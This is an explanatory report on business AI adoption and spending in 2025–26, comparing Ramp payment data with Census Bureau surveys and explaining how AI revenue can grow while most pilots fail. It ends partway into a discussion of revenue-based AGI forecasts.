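### How often ordinary IT projects miss their targets

Companies also fail at software projects that don't involve AI. The most quoted figures are from the Standish Group, a research firm that published its first *CHAOS Report* in 1994. In that report, 16% of projects finished on time, on budget and with all the planned features. Companies cancelled 31%, and the remaining 53% were late, over budget or incomplete. In the 2020 edition, 31% of projects succeeded, 19% failed and the other half fell in between.

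These figures are an unreliable base rate. Standish keeps its underlying data private, so outsiders can't check how it chose the projects. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) also objects that Standish's definitions measure how well managers estimate cost, time and features. A manager who asks for twice the money she needs will come in under budget, so her project can count as a success even if nobody uses the software, while a useful system that cost 10% more than planned does not count as one.

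Two studies that used records of actual projects are more informative. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One in six went far over budget, by 200% on average. *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* (Bloch, Blumberg and Laartz, 2012) drew on a database of more than 5,400 projects that McKinsey built with the University of Oxford, and found that large projects delivered 56% less value than predicted. This finding is the closest match to the AI surveys because it concerns benefits, though McKinsey has the same commercial interest here as in its AI research.

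A high rate of missed targets for AI is unremarkable against that record. *Large Enterprises Cut AI Spend After Majority Miss ROI Targets* (Blake, 2026) reports, citing Forrester, that most large corporate AI projects fall short of their projected return. The article's summary line puts the share at 75%, but its text says only "a majority" and gives no sample. Even 75% would be close to the 69% of ordinary projects that fell short of Standish's definition of success in 2020, and the two standards are too different for the six-point gap to be meaningful.

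Abandoned pilots are harder to compare with cancelled IT projects. Cancelling a new payroll system halfway usually wastes years of work, but a company that drops a chatbot after an eight-week trial may have achieved the trial's purpose by learning, at little expense, that the chatbot was no good. A healthy programme of experiments should therefore have a higher abandonment rate than a group of committed projects.

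The base rate is also a reason not to judge a technology by the failure rate of projects that use it. Companies moved their accounts, orders and banking onto computers in the same decades that Standish was recording these failures. The software worked well enough to change how they operated, even though most individual projects disappointed the people who planned them.

### Why companies with poor returns raise their budgets

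In its October announcement of the 3%, Gartner also reported that 85% of companies planned to spend more on AI the next year. TechSpot described executives' attitude as "blind faith". It isn't certain which year the 85% refers to, because Gartner had already reported in September 2026 that 85% of functional leaders planned to raise AI spending in 2026, based on its survey from the start of that year. If the October figure is the same result, it describes budgets that were largely spent by then and doesn't show what companies planned for 2027. The 3% and the 85% may also come from different groups of people.

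In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisations to increase AI investment over the next year, and 37% reported that AI had made some contribution to EBIT. Even if everyone in the 37% also expected an increase, at least 23% of respondents expected to spend more without reporting any such contribution. The expected increases were not all small, since 36% of respondents who were not high performers expected a rise of 10% or more.

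For many of these companies, spending more is reasonable. The insurer that spent $1 million hoping to save $3 million, and saved $2 million, missed its target but should probably expand the project. Returns can also be good but too small to notice in a company's total profit. Only 28% of McKinsey's 2026 respondents said their organisation spent more than a tenth of its technology budget on AI. A manufacturer with revenue of $1 billion, an EBIT of $100 million and a technology budget of $40 million could spend $4 million on AI. If that spending brought in $8 million, the company would double its money and raise its EBIT by 4%. It would still not be one of McKinsey's high performers, and its managers might not notice the gain in a year when the price of steel changed.

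Fear of falling behind is another motive, and it depends much less on results. When PwC (2026) surveyed chief executives, their top concern by a wide margin, cited by 42%, was whether they were transforming fast enough to keep up with technology, including AI. A bank that fears a rival will use AI to approve loans in minutes may pay for its own attempt as insurance, without expecting a profit this year. Boards add to the pressure, with 77% of members expecting AI to deliver productivity and cost savings, according to TechSpot.

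Companies also get benefits they value but can't easily convert into profit. In 2025, 64% of McKinsey's respondents whose organisations used AI said it had improved innovation, and 45% said it had improved customer satisfaction. In the 2026 report, Michael Chui of McKinsey writes that companies increasingly treat chatbots like office software, as a necessary cost of doing business. Few companies calculate a return on email, but they can still have good reason to keep paying for it.

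Companies may also keep spending on AI because they don't know what it earns and so have no clear signal to stop. Gartner's low performers could not give the rate of return for 29% of their AI initiatives. Gartner (2026) surveyed 353 data and AI leaders in late 2025 and found that only 39% of technology leaders were confident that AI spending would help their companies' financial performance. By October 2026, 44% of chief executives were struggling to demonstrate financial returns from AI to stakeholders, according to Gartner (2026). The returns may have been missing or just hard to prove, and a chief executive who has promised results to shareholders may find it easier to ask for another year than to admit that she doesn't know whether there are any returns.

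Part of the increase also happens without a decision to invest more. Under usage pricing, the bill rises whenever staff use AI more, and Gibson cites a Gartner figure that 38% of companies were over budget. A manager who sets next year's budget to match this year's actual spending has raised it without judging that AI was worth the money. Chui notes that token prices have fallen but companies' token use has grown even faster.

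Some AI spending replaces other technology spending. Nearly a third of McKinsey's 2026 respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build the same thing with coding agents. If a hospital group decides against buying a $500,000 scheduling package and spends $200,000 on agents to build its own, it spends more on AI but $300,000 less on technology overall. An executive asked only about AI's effect on profit might not think to count that saving.

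Blake's article on Forrester's research mostly describes companies moving money from ambitious projects to narrower ones, although its headline about large companies cutting AI spending seems to contradict the evidence of rising budgets. Some companies dropped plans to automate all of their customer service and instead paid for tools that track orders or handle simple returns. Many of those tools are rules-based systems that make little or no use of a language model, so this shift could reduce AI companies' revenue even if spending on automation held steady.

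By mid-2026, cost had begun to limit organisations' use of AI, but not mainly where returns were poor. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. High performers reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as other respondents.

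## Payment records and official counts of business use

Executives often can't tell what AI earns their companies, but they can more easily say whether their companies use it, and payments for it leave a record. In the United States, the finance software company Ramp tracks its customers' payments, and the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI. By the autumn of 2026, 57% of Ramp's customers were paying for AI, while the Census Bureau put the share of businesses using it at 25%. Both figures had risen over the previous year, and neither shows companies giving up AI in large numbers.

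### The Ramp AI Index

Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it has records of what its customers buy. For its monthly index, Ramp searches the card, invoice and bank-transfer payments of more than 85,000 American businesses for AI products, using sellers' names and receipt text. A business counts as an adopter in any month in which it pays for at least one AI product, so a design studio with a single $20 chatbot subscription counts the same as a bank that spends $1 million on coding agents. A business whose staff use only free tools or their own accounts doesn't count.

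Ramp acknowledges that its customers tend to be larger and faster-growing than the typical American business and to adopt new technology sooner, though software start-ups make up less than a tenth of them. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, but that figure covers only Ramp's customers.

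The share was 35.5% in March 2025, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2025* (2025). The latest figure, for October 2026, comes from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

| Month | Pay for any AI | Pay OpenAI | Pay Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 35.5% | | |
| September 2025 | 43.8% | 35.6% | |
| December 2025 | 46.6% | 36.8% | 16.7% |
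| January 2026 | 46.8% | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April 2026 | 50.6% | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* shows Anthropic taking the lead in April 2026, about when its run-rate revenue also overtook OpenAI's. Ramp changed how it tracks payments to the two companies that summer, so their shares before and after the change aren't fully comparable. *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp's first update to use the new method, put OpenAI's share at 39.5%, about seven points above the April figure, even though it had fallen by 0.1 points that month. The change doesn't seem to have affected the overall adoption share, since Ramp's current data still imply 43.8% for September 2025, the number it published at the time.

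Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In January 2026, 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. By October, the shares of businesses paying each company added up to 85.4%, but 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both, or about half of those paying for AI.

### How many businesses keep paying

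Businesses that buy AI have become more likely to keep it. According to Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025), barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2022 were still subscribed at the end of that year, compared with more than 80% in 2024. Most of 2022 came before ChatGPT, so the two groups were buying very different products. Because the measure stops in December, a company that subscribed in October also had to stay only two or three months to be counted as keeping its subscription.

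A cancellation rate gives a better idea of what happens over a full year. In early 2026 about 4% of businesses cancelled OpenAI each month, and about the same share cancelled Anthropic. If every customer were equally likely to cancel, the share still paying would be:

after 6 months: 0.96⁶ ≈ 78%

after 12 months: 0.96¹² ≈ 61%

The six-month result is close to Ramp's 80% for 2024, as expected if the average subscriber had about half a year left to cancel. The 61% is probably too low for AI as a whole, because a business that cancels with one seller may still be paying another. It also doesn't measure how much the remaining customers spend. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which also relies on transaction records, found a similar move from sporadic to consistent use.

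### The Census Bureau's survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey represents American employers much better than Ramp's customer list does. Every two weeks it goes to about 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business gets it once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). From September 2023 the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

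The Census Bureau's earlier question about using AI to produce goods or services missed a lot of business use. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's account of its interviews with respondents. Some had answered no because they didn't think of their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 17%. Almost none of that jump came from growth in AI use, so the old and new series can't be joined.

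Use grew quickly within each series. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the rate under the old wording rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. Under the new wording, it rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to a table of the Bureau's results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Because of an executive order, the Bureau then changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name has had no visible effect on the series.

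Large companies use AI most. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30% in February. The average was 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and between 21% and 24% for every smaller group. Small businesses far outnumber large ones, so they pull the national rate down. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) found that 18% of businesses used AI around the end of 2025, but that the share was 32% when each business was weighted by its number of employees. The weighted share is much closer to the share of workers who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, which Allen reports was 41%.

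The survey also asks whether businesses expect to use AI in the next six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% said they did, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These expectations have become more accurate. In 2023, businesses expected use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a government paper that TechInformed summarises. By contrast, a Federal Reserve note (2026) found that use in mid-2025 matched what businesses had planned at the start of that year. By November 2026, 25.0% of businesses used AI, a higher share than had expected to in any survey from the previous winter or spring.

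### Why Ramp's figure is more than twice as high

Ramp's larger customers and different mix of industries explain only part of the gap between its figures and the Census Bureau's, because the two sources still differ substantially on businesses of the same kind.

| Businesses | Pay for AI (Ramp, September 2026) | Use AI (Census Bureau) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.9% | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Large | 65.7% | 40.7% (250 or more employees, average to early October) |
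| Information | 79.9% | 39.7% (May 2026) |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | 33.9% (May 2026) |
| Health care | 42.5% | 27.6% (early October, with social assistance) |
| Retail | 49.9% | About 14% (May 2026) |

The national rate rose by about four points between May and September, so the May figures would be somewhat higher by September, but not nearly enough to close the gap. One remaining explanation is that businesses that manage their spending through Ramp are keener on technology than others of their size. Another is that the Census Bureau's survey still misses some use, because the person who fills in the form may not know that a marketing manager has put a chatbot subscription on the company card. Ramp's records include that payment. Ramp also counts a whole month, while the Census Bureau asks about two weeks. Free tools should narrow the gap, because they count in the survey but not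 in Ramp's index.

European data suggest that the survey misses some use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey in 32 countries that asks businesses with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), about 4% of EU businesses used AI in production, and on average five times as many used it for any purpose, which would be about a fifth. Marketing and sales was the most common use.

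The economists then applied the European pattern to the United States. In early 2025, about 7% of American businesses used AI in production, which would imply that 34% used it for any purpose. With its new question, the Census Bureau found only 17% at the end of that year. Leaving out the smallest businesses made little difference, and the economists suspect that a list of specific technologies reminds people of uses that a general question doesn't. The same calculation for October 2025 gives 45%, almost exactly Ramp's figure at the time. Ramp's figure may therefore be less exaggerated than it first appears, though the match could be a coincidence, because American businesses may not follow the European pattern.

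### How much the typical business spends

Neither share measures how much a business uses AI. According to Kharazian, the median business paying for AI on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee. At those rates, one top business with 160 employees would spend about $1.6 million a month, as much as a thousand median businesses with 100 employees each. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

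Adoption shares therefore mainly measure diffusion. They can keep rising with little effect on AI companies' revenue, and they are weak evidence of how much work AI has taken over. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7% reported no change, as Tabarrok notes.

Ramp began breaking down spending by department in November 2026. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending it could classify, which fits SemiAnalysis's estimate that coding brings in over 70% of the two AI companies' revenue. The share from customer service and support teams rose from 0.8% of the total in June to 13.3% in October. This is the clearest sign in payment records so far of large spending outside software, but it covers only a few months, and Kharazian expects much of this work to go to cheaper models.

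Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65% in October, or about 22% at an annual rate. Ramp's data are too noisy to show which seller gained. By Kharazian's monthly count, spending on Anthropic's tokens rose by only 0.5%, while Anthropic's own run-rate rose by 14%. But Ramp's weekly figures, from a smaller group of customers, imply a rise of about 28% between late September and late October.

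*2026* (2026), by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates spending by all businesses at $177 billion for the year, more than four times the previous year's total. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, so it gains if investors believe the market is growing fast. Its estimate also covers much more than the sales of the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Together they took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, including sales to consumers, and four such quarters would total $108 billion.

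### Whether businesses are giving AI up

For a few months in 2025, both sources seemed to show businesses backing away from AI. Ramp's share dipped in June. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025) reported a recovery, but the share fell by 0.7 points in September, and Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that it was flat at 45% in November. In the Census Bureau's survey, use by the largest companies fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer, and an investment firm's chart of the decline circulated within weeks of the MIT report. Neither decline lasted, and Ramp's share reached a new high in December and has since risen by ten points.

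A mass exit of OpenAI's business customers would have shown up quickly in Ramp's data. OpenAI's share of businesses on Ramp held at 40.6% in October. If 4% of those customers still cancel each month, OpenAI loses about 1.6% of all businesses on Ramp monthly, and about as many must have signed up to keep its share steady. If cancellations doubled and sign-ups stayed the same, its share would fall by about 1.6 points in the first month and by more than four points within three months.

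Reported declines in spending need more caution because late payments change the figures. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that the top 1% of businesses cut their spending per employee by 9.7% in August 2026, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp now puts the August figure at $8,568, so there may have been no cut.

These series overstate some companies' cutbacks in AI use and miss others. Kharazian told The Information that in 2025 more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions, while spending on direct access to models kept climbing. Google had also begun including its Gemini chatbot in its office software. A company that switches from ChatGPT to Gemini this way disappears from Ramp's count if it pays for no other AI, even though its staff use AI as much as before. But a manufacturer that abandons a $300,000 tool for checking contracts and keeps five chatbot subscriptions still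 counts as an adopter in Ramp's index, and probably still tells the Census Bureau that it uses AI, even though its pilot failed.

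## How revenue can soar while most pilots fail

A high failure rate for pilots is compatible with fast-growing AI revenue, because surveys usually count each firm equally, while a firm's contribution to an AI company's revenue depends on how much it pays.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 firms try a product from the same AI company. Of these, 950 spend $50,000 each on a pilot, get nothing useful from it and stop. The other 50 spend $10 million each, find that the product works, and triple their spending the next year. All the numbers are invented.

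| | Firms | Revenue in year one | Revenue in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after a pilot | 950 | $47.5 million | $0 |
| Continue | 50 | $500 million | $1,500 million |
| Total | 1,000 | $547.5 million | $1,500 million |

A survey of these firms would find a 95% failure rate. The AI company loses 95% of its customers, but its revenue grows 2.7-fold because the firms that left had provided less than 9% of it. In general, if no new customers arrive:

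revenue growth = share of first-year revenue from firms that stay × growth in those firms' spending

Here that is 0.913 × 3, or about 2.74. The result depends on the successful firms having spent far more than the others from the start. If all 1,000 firms had spent the same amount, $547,500, the 50 that stayed would have provided only 5% of revenue. Even after they tripled their spending, the company would take in $82 million, 85% less than the year before.

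The example's unequal spending is realistic, because pilots are small by design and few firms spend $10 million on a tool before using it widely. But the example probably exaggerates the revenue from failed pilots, since most of the organisations in the MIT report's 95% never piloted a specialised tool. AI companies also receive only part of the money spent on many pilots. When a law firm pays $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool, the AI company gets only what the tool's vendor pays to use its model.

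A firm that a survey counts as a failure can also be one of an AI company's largest customers. If a bank runs 20 pilots, 19 may fail while the last, a coding agent, expands until the bank spends $20 million a year on it. The bank's pilot failure rate would then be 95%.

### Anthropic's large and small customers

Spending varies even more among Anthropic's customers than among the firms in the example. The figures below cover the twelve months to September 2026 and come from Sacra's account of the first amendment to the prospectus.

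| Customers | Number | Revenue | Share of revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent at least $100,000 | Over 11,900 | $26.1 billion | 74% | About $2.2 million |
| Spent less | About 40 million | About $9.2 billion | 26% | About $230 |

The lower average is close to the price of a year's basic Claude subscription at $20 a month, so most of the 40 million are probably individuals. Rijo describes the larger customers as "organisations and prosumers", so they also include people who buy a product for themselves but use it like professionals. About 10,000 of these 11,900 customers spent less than $1 million, so a minority of very large accounts raises the average to $2.2 million.

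Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They spent $8.3 billion, an average of about $1.7 billion each, though no single customer exceeded 10% of revenue. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025. QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), citing Reuters on a leaked version of the prospectus, reports that two unnamed customers accounted for 12% each that year. By the third quarter of 2026, the top five's share had fallen to about 21%, according to Sacra.

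Some investors have guessed that the two customers of 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which both sell coding tools that run on several companies' models. If so, Anthropic's customer list makes demand look more concentrated than it was, because those two customers were paying for models used by many programmers at other firms. But Ramp's payment records show similar concentration among businesses that use AI themselves.

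Concentrated spending is therefore well established. It explains how most pilots could fail without much effect on revenue, but it doesn't show that the big spenders succeeded, as the 50 firms in the example did. Uber, for instance, spent heavily on coding agents, but its chief operating officer couldn't link them to more useful features. A company in that position adds millions to AI companies' revenue and may truthfully tell a survey that it has seen no measurable return.

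### Why 900% retention doesn't mean customers stay

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, far higher than analysts had expected. In June, before the prospectus figures were available, PitchBook (2026) had estimated it at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

Net revenue retention measures spending by last year's customers, though it is easy to mistake for a renewal rate. Customers who leave count as zero, but those who stay can increase their spending by more than enough to make up for them. In the worked example, total spending by last year's customers rose from $547.5 million to $1,500 million, so the AI company's net revenue retention is 274% even though only one customer in 20 stayed.

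Anthropic's 900% could therefore come from very different groups of customers. If they all stayed, their spending rose ninefold on average. If customers who had provided half of the earlier revenue left, the rest must have increased their spending 18-fold on average. In both cases, many pilots could have failed among customers who had spent little. But the figure makes it very unlikely that Anthropic's big customers of 2025 were generally disappointed with its models and cut back. Part of the increase probably came from the change in Enterprise pricing, though, not from greater use.

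### Pilots of 2024 models, revenue from 2026 models

Timing can also explain how revenue grew while most pilots failed. The pilots in the MIT study had to end by about December 2024, and Anthropic's run-rate the next month was only $0.9 billion. Nolan reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and 88% of the revenue it recognised between January 2025 and September 2026 came in 2026. Even if every customer Anthropic had in 2024 had been running a failed pilot and left, the loss would be hard to see in the later accounts.

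Large accounts also multiplied soon after better coding models came out in late 2025. The number of companies spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic rose from 500 in February 2026 to over 1,000 by early April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. An insurer whose claims assistant failed in 2024 could easily have been among them. If it had reported that failure in a survey in early 2025, its answer would still have been correct, but about a product that companies had since stopped buying.

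But revenue was already soaring while those pilots were failing. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that its number of accounts with run-rate revenue above $100,000 had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. Most of that growth came before the models of late 2025. By the following spring, better models had not raised the share of McKinsey's respondents who saw any contribution to profit from AI, though such gains may take longer to appear. Timing therefore explains much of the size of the gap between a 2025 failure rate and 2026 revenue, but the gap existed before the models improved.

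Timing is the explanation for the gap that bears most directly on AGI. If a pilot that failed with a 2024 model would succeed with a 2026 model at the same firm, using the same procedures, then the technology has improved at the work the firm needed. Concentrated spending does not imply such improvement, because the worked example produces the same result with a model that never changes.

### Use outside formal pilots

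Some AI revenue comes from people who never took part in a company pilot, including the many workers who use chatbots for their jobs unofficially. If these people pay for themselves, they can't account for most of Anthropic's revenue. Subscriptions, including seats that companies buy for their staff, brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of revenue. All customers who spent less than $100,000 a year, including many small businesses, provided 26% over twelve months. Individuals matter more to OpenAI's revenue because its consumer business is larger, though many of its consumers use ChatGPT for non-work tasks such as recipes and homework.

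Developers could account for much more, because their employers often take over the bill. In January, 30 engineers at an insurer might expense $20 subscriptions. By June their manager has opened a company account, and they are spending $40,000 a month on coding agents. Nobody set a trial period or defined success. If the insurer's official AI pilot, in claims, fails in the same half-year, an executive asked about pilots will report one pilot and one failure, while the AI company has gained a customer worth $480,000 a year.

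Anthropic credits unofficial adoption with much of Claude's spread, and coding probably brings in most of the two companies' revenue, so a large part of the total could have bypassed formal pilots. But nobody seems to have measured how much did, and a large company is unlikely to spend $10 million a year without a formal decision at some point. Unofficial adoption probably explains the start of many accounts better than their present size.

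### Spending driven by fear of missing out

AI revenue could also soar while pilots fail if companies are wasting money on AI. Axios reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told CNBC in June 2026 that companies' concern about costs was "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

Companies may keep paying for AI because they fear missing out. PwC reported that chief executives worry about falling behind on technology, which fits this explanation. A company that buys AI mainly because its rivals do will tolerate poor results for a while. But it can also stop quickly, since many of Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending at any time. Some did, but customers' total spending still rose ninefold in a year.

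Customers have also committed more money in advance. Anthropic's contracted future revenue rose from $10.8 billion in June 2026 to $13.8 billion in September, according to Sacra. A customer that signs such a contract after months of paying by usage presumably expects the benefits to continue. Still, the $13.8 billion is less than Anthropic took in during the third quarter, and discounts for minimum spending gave customers another reason to sign.

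Fear-driven spending could also continue easily in the year to September 2026. Enthusiasm was rising, and most of the money came in after January, so many companies had not yet had to set an annual budget at their new level of use.

### Circular financing

Critics of the AI boom often argue that AI companies and their suppliers are paying one another with the same money. The German broadcaster DW explains that in circular financing, one company invests in or lends to another, which then buys the first company's products. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker books $10 billion of sales, even though no outside customer has paid anything yet.

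*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, measured how common such links are. It found 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI firms between 2021 and 2025, and counted a relationship as circular if the two firms also traded with each other at any point in those years. Circular deals made up 16% of the deals between AI firms but 46% of their value. The 46% probably overstates how much of the money was circular, because it includes the full value of a funding round even if only one of several investors traded with the company. The trade may also have been unrelated to the investment.

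The direction of the money matters more for AI revenue than the total. Frost and colleagues distinguish investors that supply the company they fund, investors that buy from it, and pairs of firms that sell to each other. In 64% of the relationships, the investor was the supplier. The best-known deals are of this kind. Nvidia was OpenAI's main supplier of AI chips when it committed $30 billion to the company's February 2026 funding round, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud provider and had invested more than $13 billion, according to IDC (2026). These deals can inflate sales at Nvidia and Microsoft, but they don't add to OpenAI's revenue because OpenAI is the buyer.

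*Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, by the economist Baker (2026), argues that a substantial part of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, for computing comes from those two investors, either directly or because their backing encouraged others to invest. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, and Alphabet invested $10 billion in 2026. Baker's argument describes 2025 well. In the first nine months of that year, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in only $2.5 billion from customers. But in the same months of 2026 it spent $18.8 billion and took in $33.2 billion, so customers' payments more than covered that spending.

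Investors' money can still raise AI revenue indirectly, by letting a company charge less than its costs or build capacity before it has the customers to pay for it. It raises revenue directly when an investor is also a customer. Microsoft, for example, has invested in Anthropic and owns GitHub, whose Copilot offers Claude. Quartz quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying of such alliances, "We are increasingly going to be customers of each other." Some investors guessed that Copilot was one of Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025. If they were right, one of Anthropic's backers was also providing a good part of its revenue. But Copilot has its own users, so that revenue is artificial only to the extent that Microsoft charges them less than it pays for the models.

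Analysts disagree about how dangerous these links are. Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley warned, according to Quartz, that they can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, told DW that he saw no risk to the whole industry, and DW reports that he thinks the largest technology companies' finances are strong enough to limit the danger. Even if the investors could absorb a loss, as he argues, they could still be paying for demand that would not otherwise exist.

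### AI start-ups as customers

Investors probably add more to AI companies' revenue by funding start-ups that buy AI models. A start-up that sells a coding assistant might collect $20 million a year from users and spend $30 million on models, with venture capitalists covering the difference and all its other costs. The model company would book $30 million of revenue, but users would have paid for only two-thirds of it. If the venture capitalists stopped funding the start-up, it would have to raise its prices, limit use or close, and the model company's revenue would fall.

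This is a serious possibility, since most of the top 1% of businesses by AI spending in Ramp's data are venture-backed. But a venture-backed company can have profitable customers, and one that loses money may be losing it on salaries rather than on reselling AI. If Anthropic's five largest customers were all start-ups and investors covered a third of their bills, investors would be funding about 8% of Anthropic's revenue. The share could be higher, because the thousands of smaller accounts could include many more such start-ups.

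Even a much larger share could not explain Anthropic's growth by itself. If half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from wasteful or investor-funded spending, and none did a year earlier, the rest of its revenue would still have grown about sixfold. Spending without a return may therefore make the level of AI revenue misleading, which should worry investors in AI companies. But such spending would have to account for nearly all the revenue for the rest to have stayed flat.

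### What would separate the explanations

The explanations can all be partly true, and total revenue and the number of failed pilots can't show how much each contributes. More detailed evidence could, because each explanation implies something different about which customers keep paying and why.

| Explanation | What to expect if it matters most |
|---|---|
| Concentrated spending | Customers who spent thousands often leave, while those who spent millions renew |
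| Timing | Firms that repeat a failed 2024 pilot with a current model usually succeed |
| Use outside pilots | Firms that report failed pilots have large AI bills in departments that ran none |
| Fear of missing out | Large customers cut their spending at the next budget, even if the tools have improved |
| Investors' money | Start-ups pay more for models than their users pay them, and buy less when funding dries up |

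Renewal rates by customer size would be the most useful addition to the accounts. Morningstar's analyst had hoped the prospectus would show whether customers consistently expand their spending, but net revenue retention measures this only for customers as a group. One seller's renewal rate can also be a misleading measure of demand for AI in general, because customers can switch sellers. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. To measure overall demand, researchers would need to follow each customer's spending across all sellers.

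Researchers could test whether spending on AI pays off by looking at customers' profit margins. For a start-up that resells AI, the useful figure is gross margin, the revenue left after the cost of providing the service. If it is above zero, users are paying enough to cover the cost of the models. The test is harder for an ordinary company such as a retailer, whose margin can rise because of AI or because rents fell. Researchers would have to compare many firms that adopted AI heavily with similar firms that did not.

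The renewal test will become much more informative in 2027. By then, a company that raised its spending tenfold in March 2026 will have a full year of bills and will have to budget for them. If most such companies keep spending after that, fear of missing out becomes a much less likely explanation. If they cut back while prices are falling and models are improving, much of the 2026 revenue probably came from expensive experiments that vendors counted as sales long before customers could tell they had failed.

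## How forecasters read the revenue growth

A forecaster can use AI revenue as evidence without knowing whether the customers profit from what they buy. In revenue extrapolation, the forecaster projects the growth of that revenue forward and dates AGI to when revenue reaches a level that seems to require it. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, set out the plainest version early in 2026.

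### Larsen's argument

Larsen draws his conclusion from two premises:

1. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at that rate.
2. The leading AI company will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.
3. On that trend Anthropic reaches $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI arrives between those dates.

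Larsen defined AGI as AI so useful that AI research would slow down more if the AIs disappeared than if the human researchers did. This is a narrower milestone than AI that can do roughly all cognitive work, though he thought the argument held for any reasonable definition. He preferred revenue to other measures because it tracks what AI does in the world. It is much harder to say what benchmark score or amount of computing would correspond to AGI.

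Larsen supports the two ends of his range differently. He chose $100 billion as the lower end because AGI in 2026 seemed unlikely to him, so that figure depends on his guess about when AGI will arrive. For the upper end, he reasoned that if one company earned $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of today's world output, the whole AI industry would probably earn between half and all of world output, which is hard to imagine without AGI. This assumes the leading company has only 10% to 20% of the industry's revenue. Anthropic's share in the summer of 2026 was more like a third, going by an estimate that You and Bye cite of nearly $200 billion a year for all generative AI. If the leader kept a third while earning $10 trillion, the industry would earn about $30 trillion, or less than a third of world output. That is still enormous, but it is easier to imagine without AGI than the total Larsen assumed.

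Larsen himself called the first premise dubious. He expected revenue growth to slow but didn't know when, and he could also imagine it continuing all the way to AGI.

### How the date moves if growth slows

In its first year the trend has nearly held. Anthropic's run-rate went from $9 billion to about $81 billion in the first ten months of 2026, and a further 23% by the end of December would bring it to $100 billion. But growth was much slower after July than before, and the upper end of the range is sensitive to the pace from here:

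years to reach a target = ln(target ÷ current run-rate) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

From $81 billion, $10 trillion is a 123-fold increase. The dates below count from the end of October 2026.

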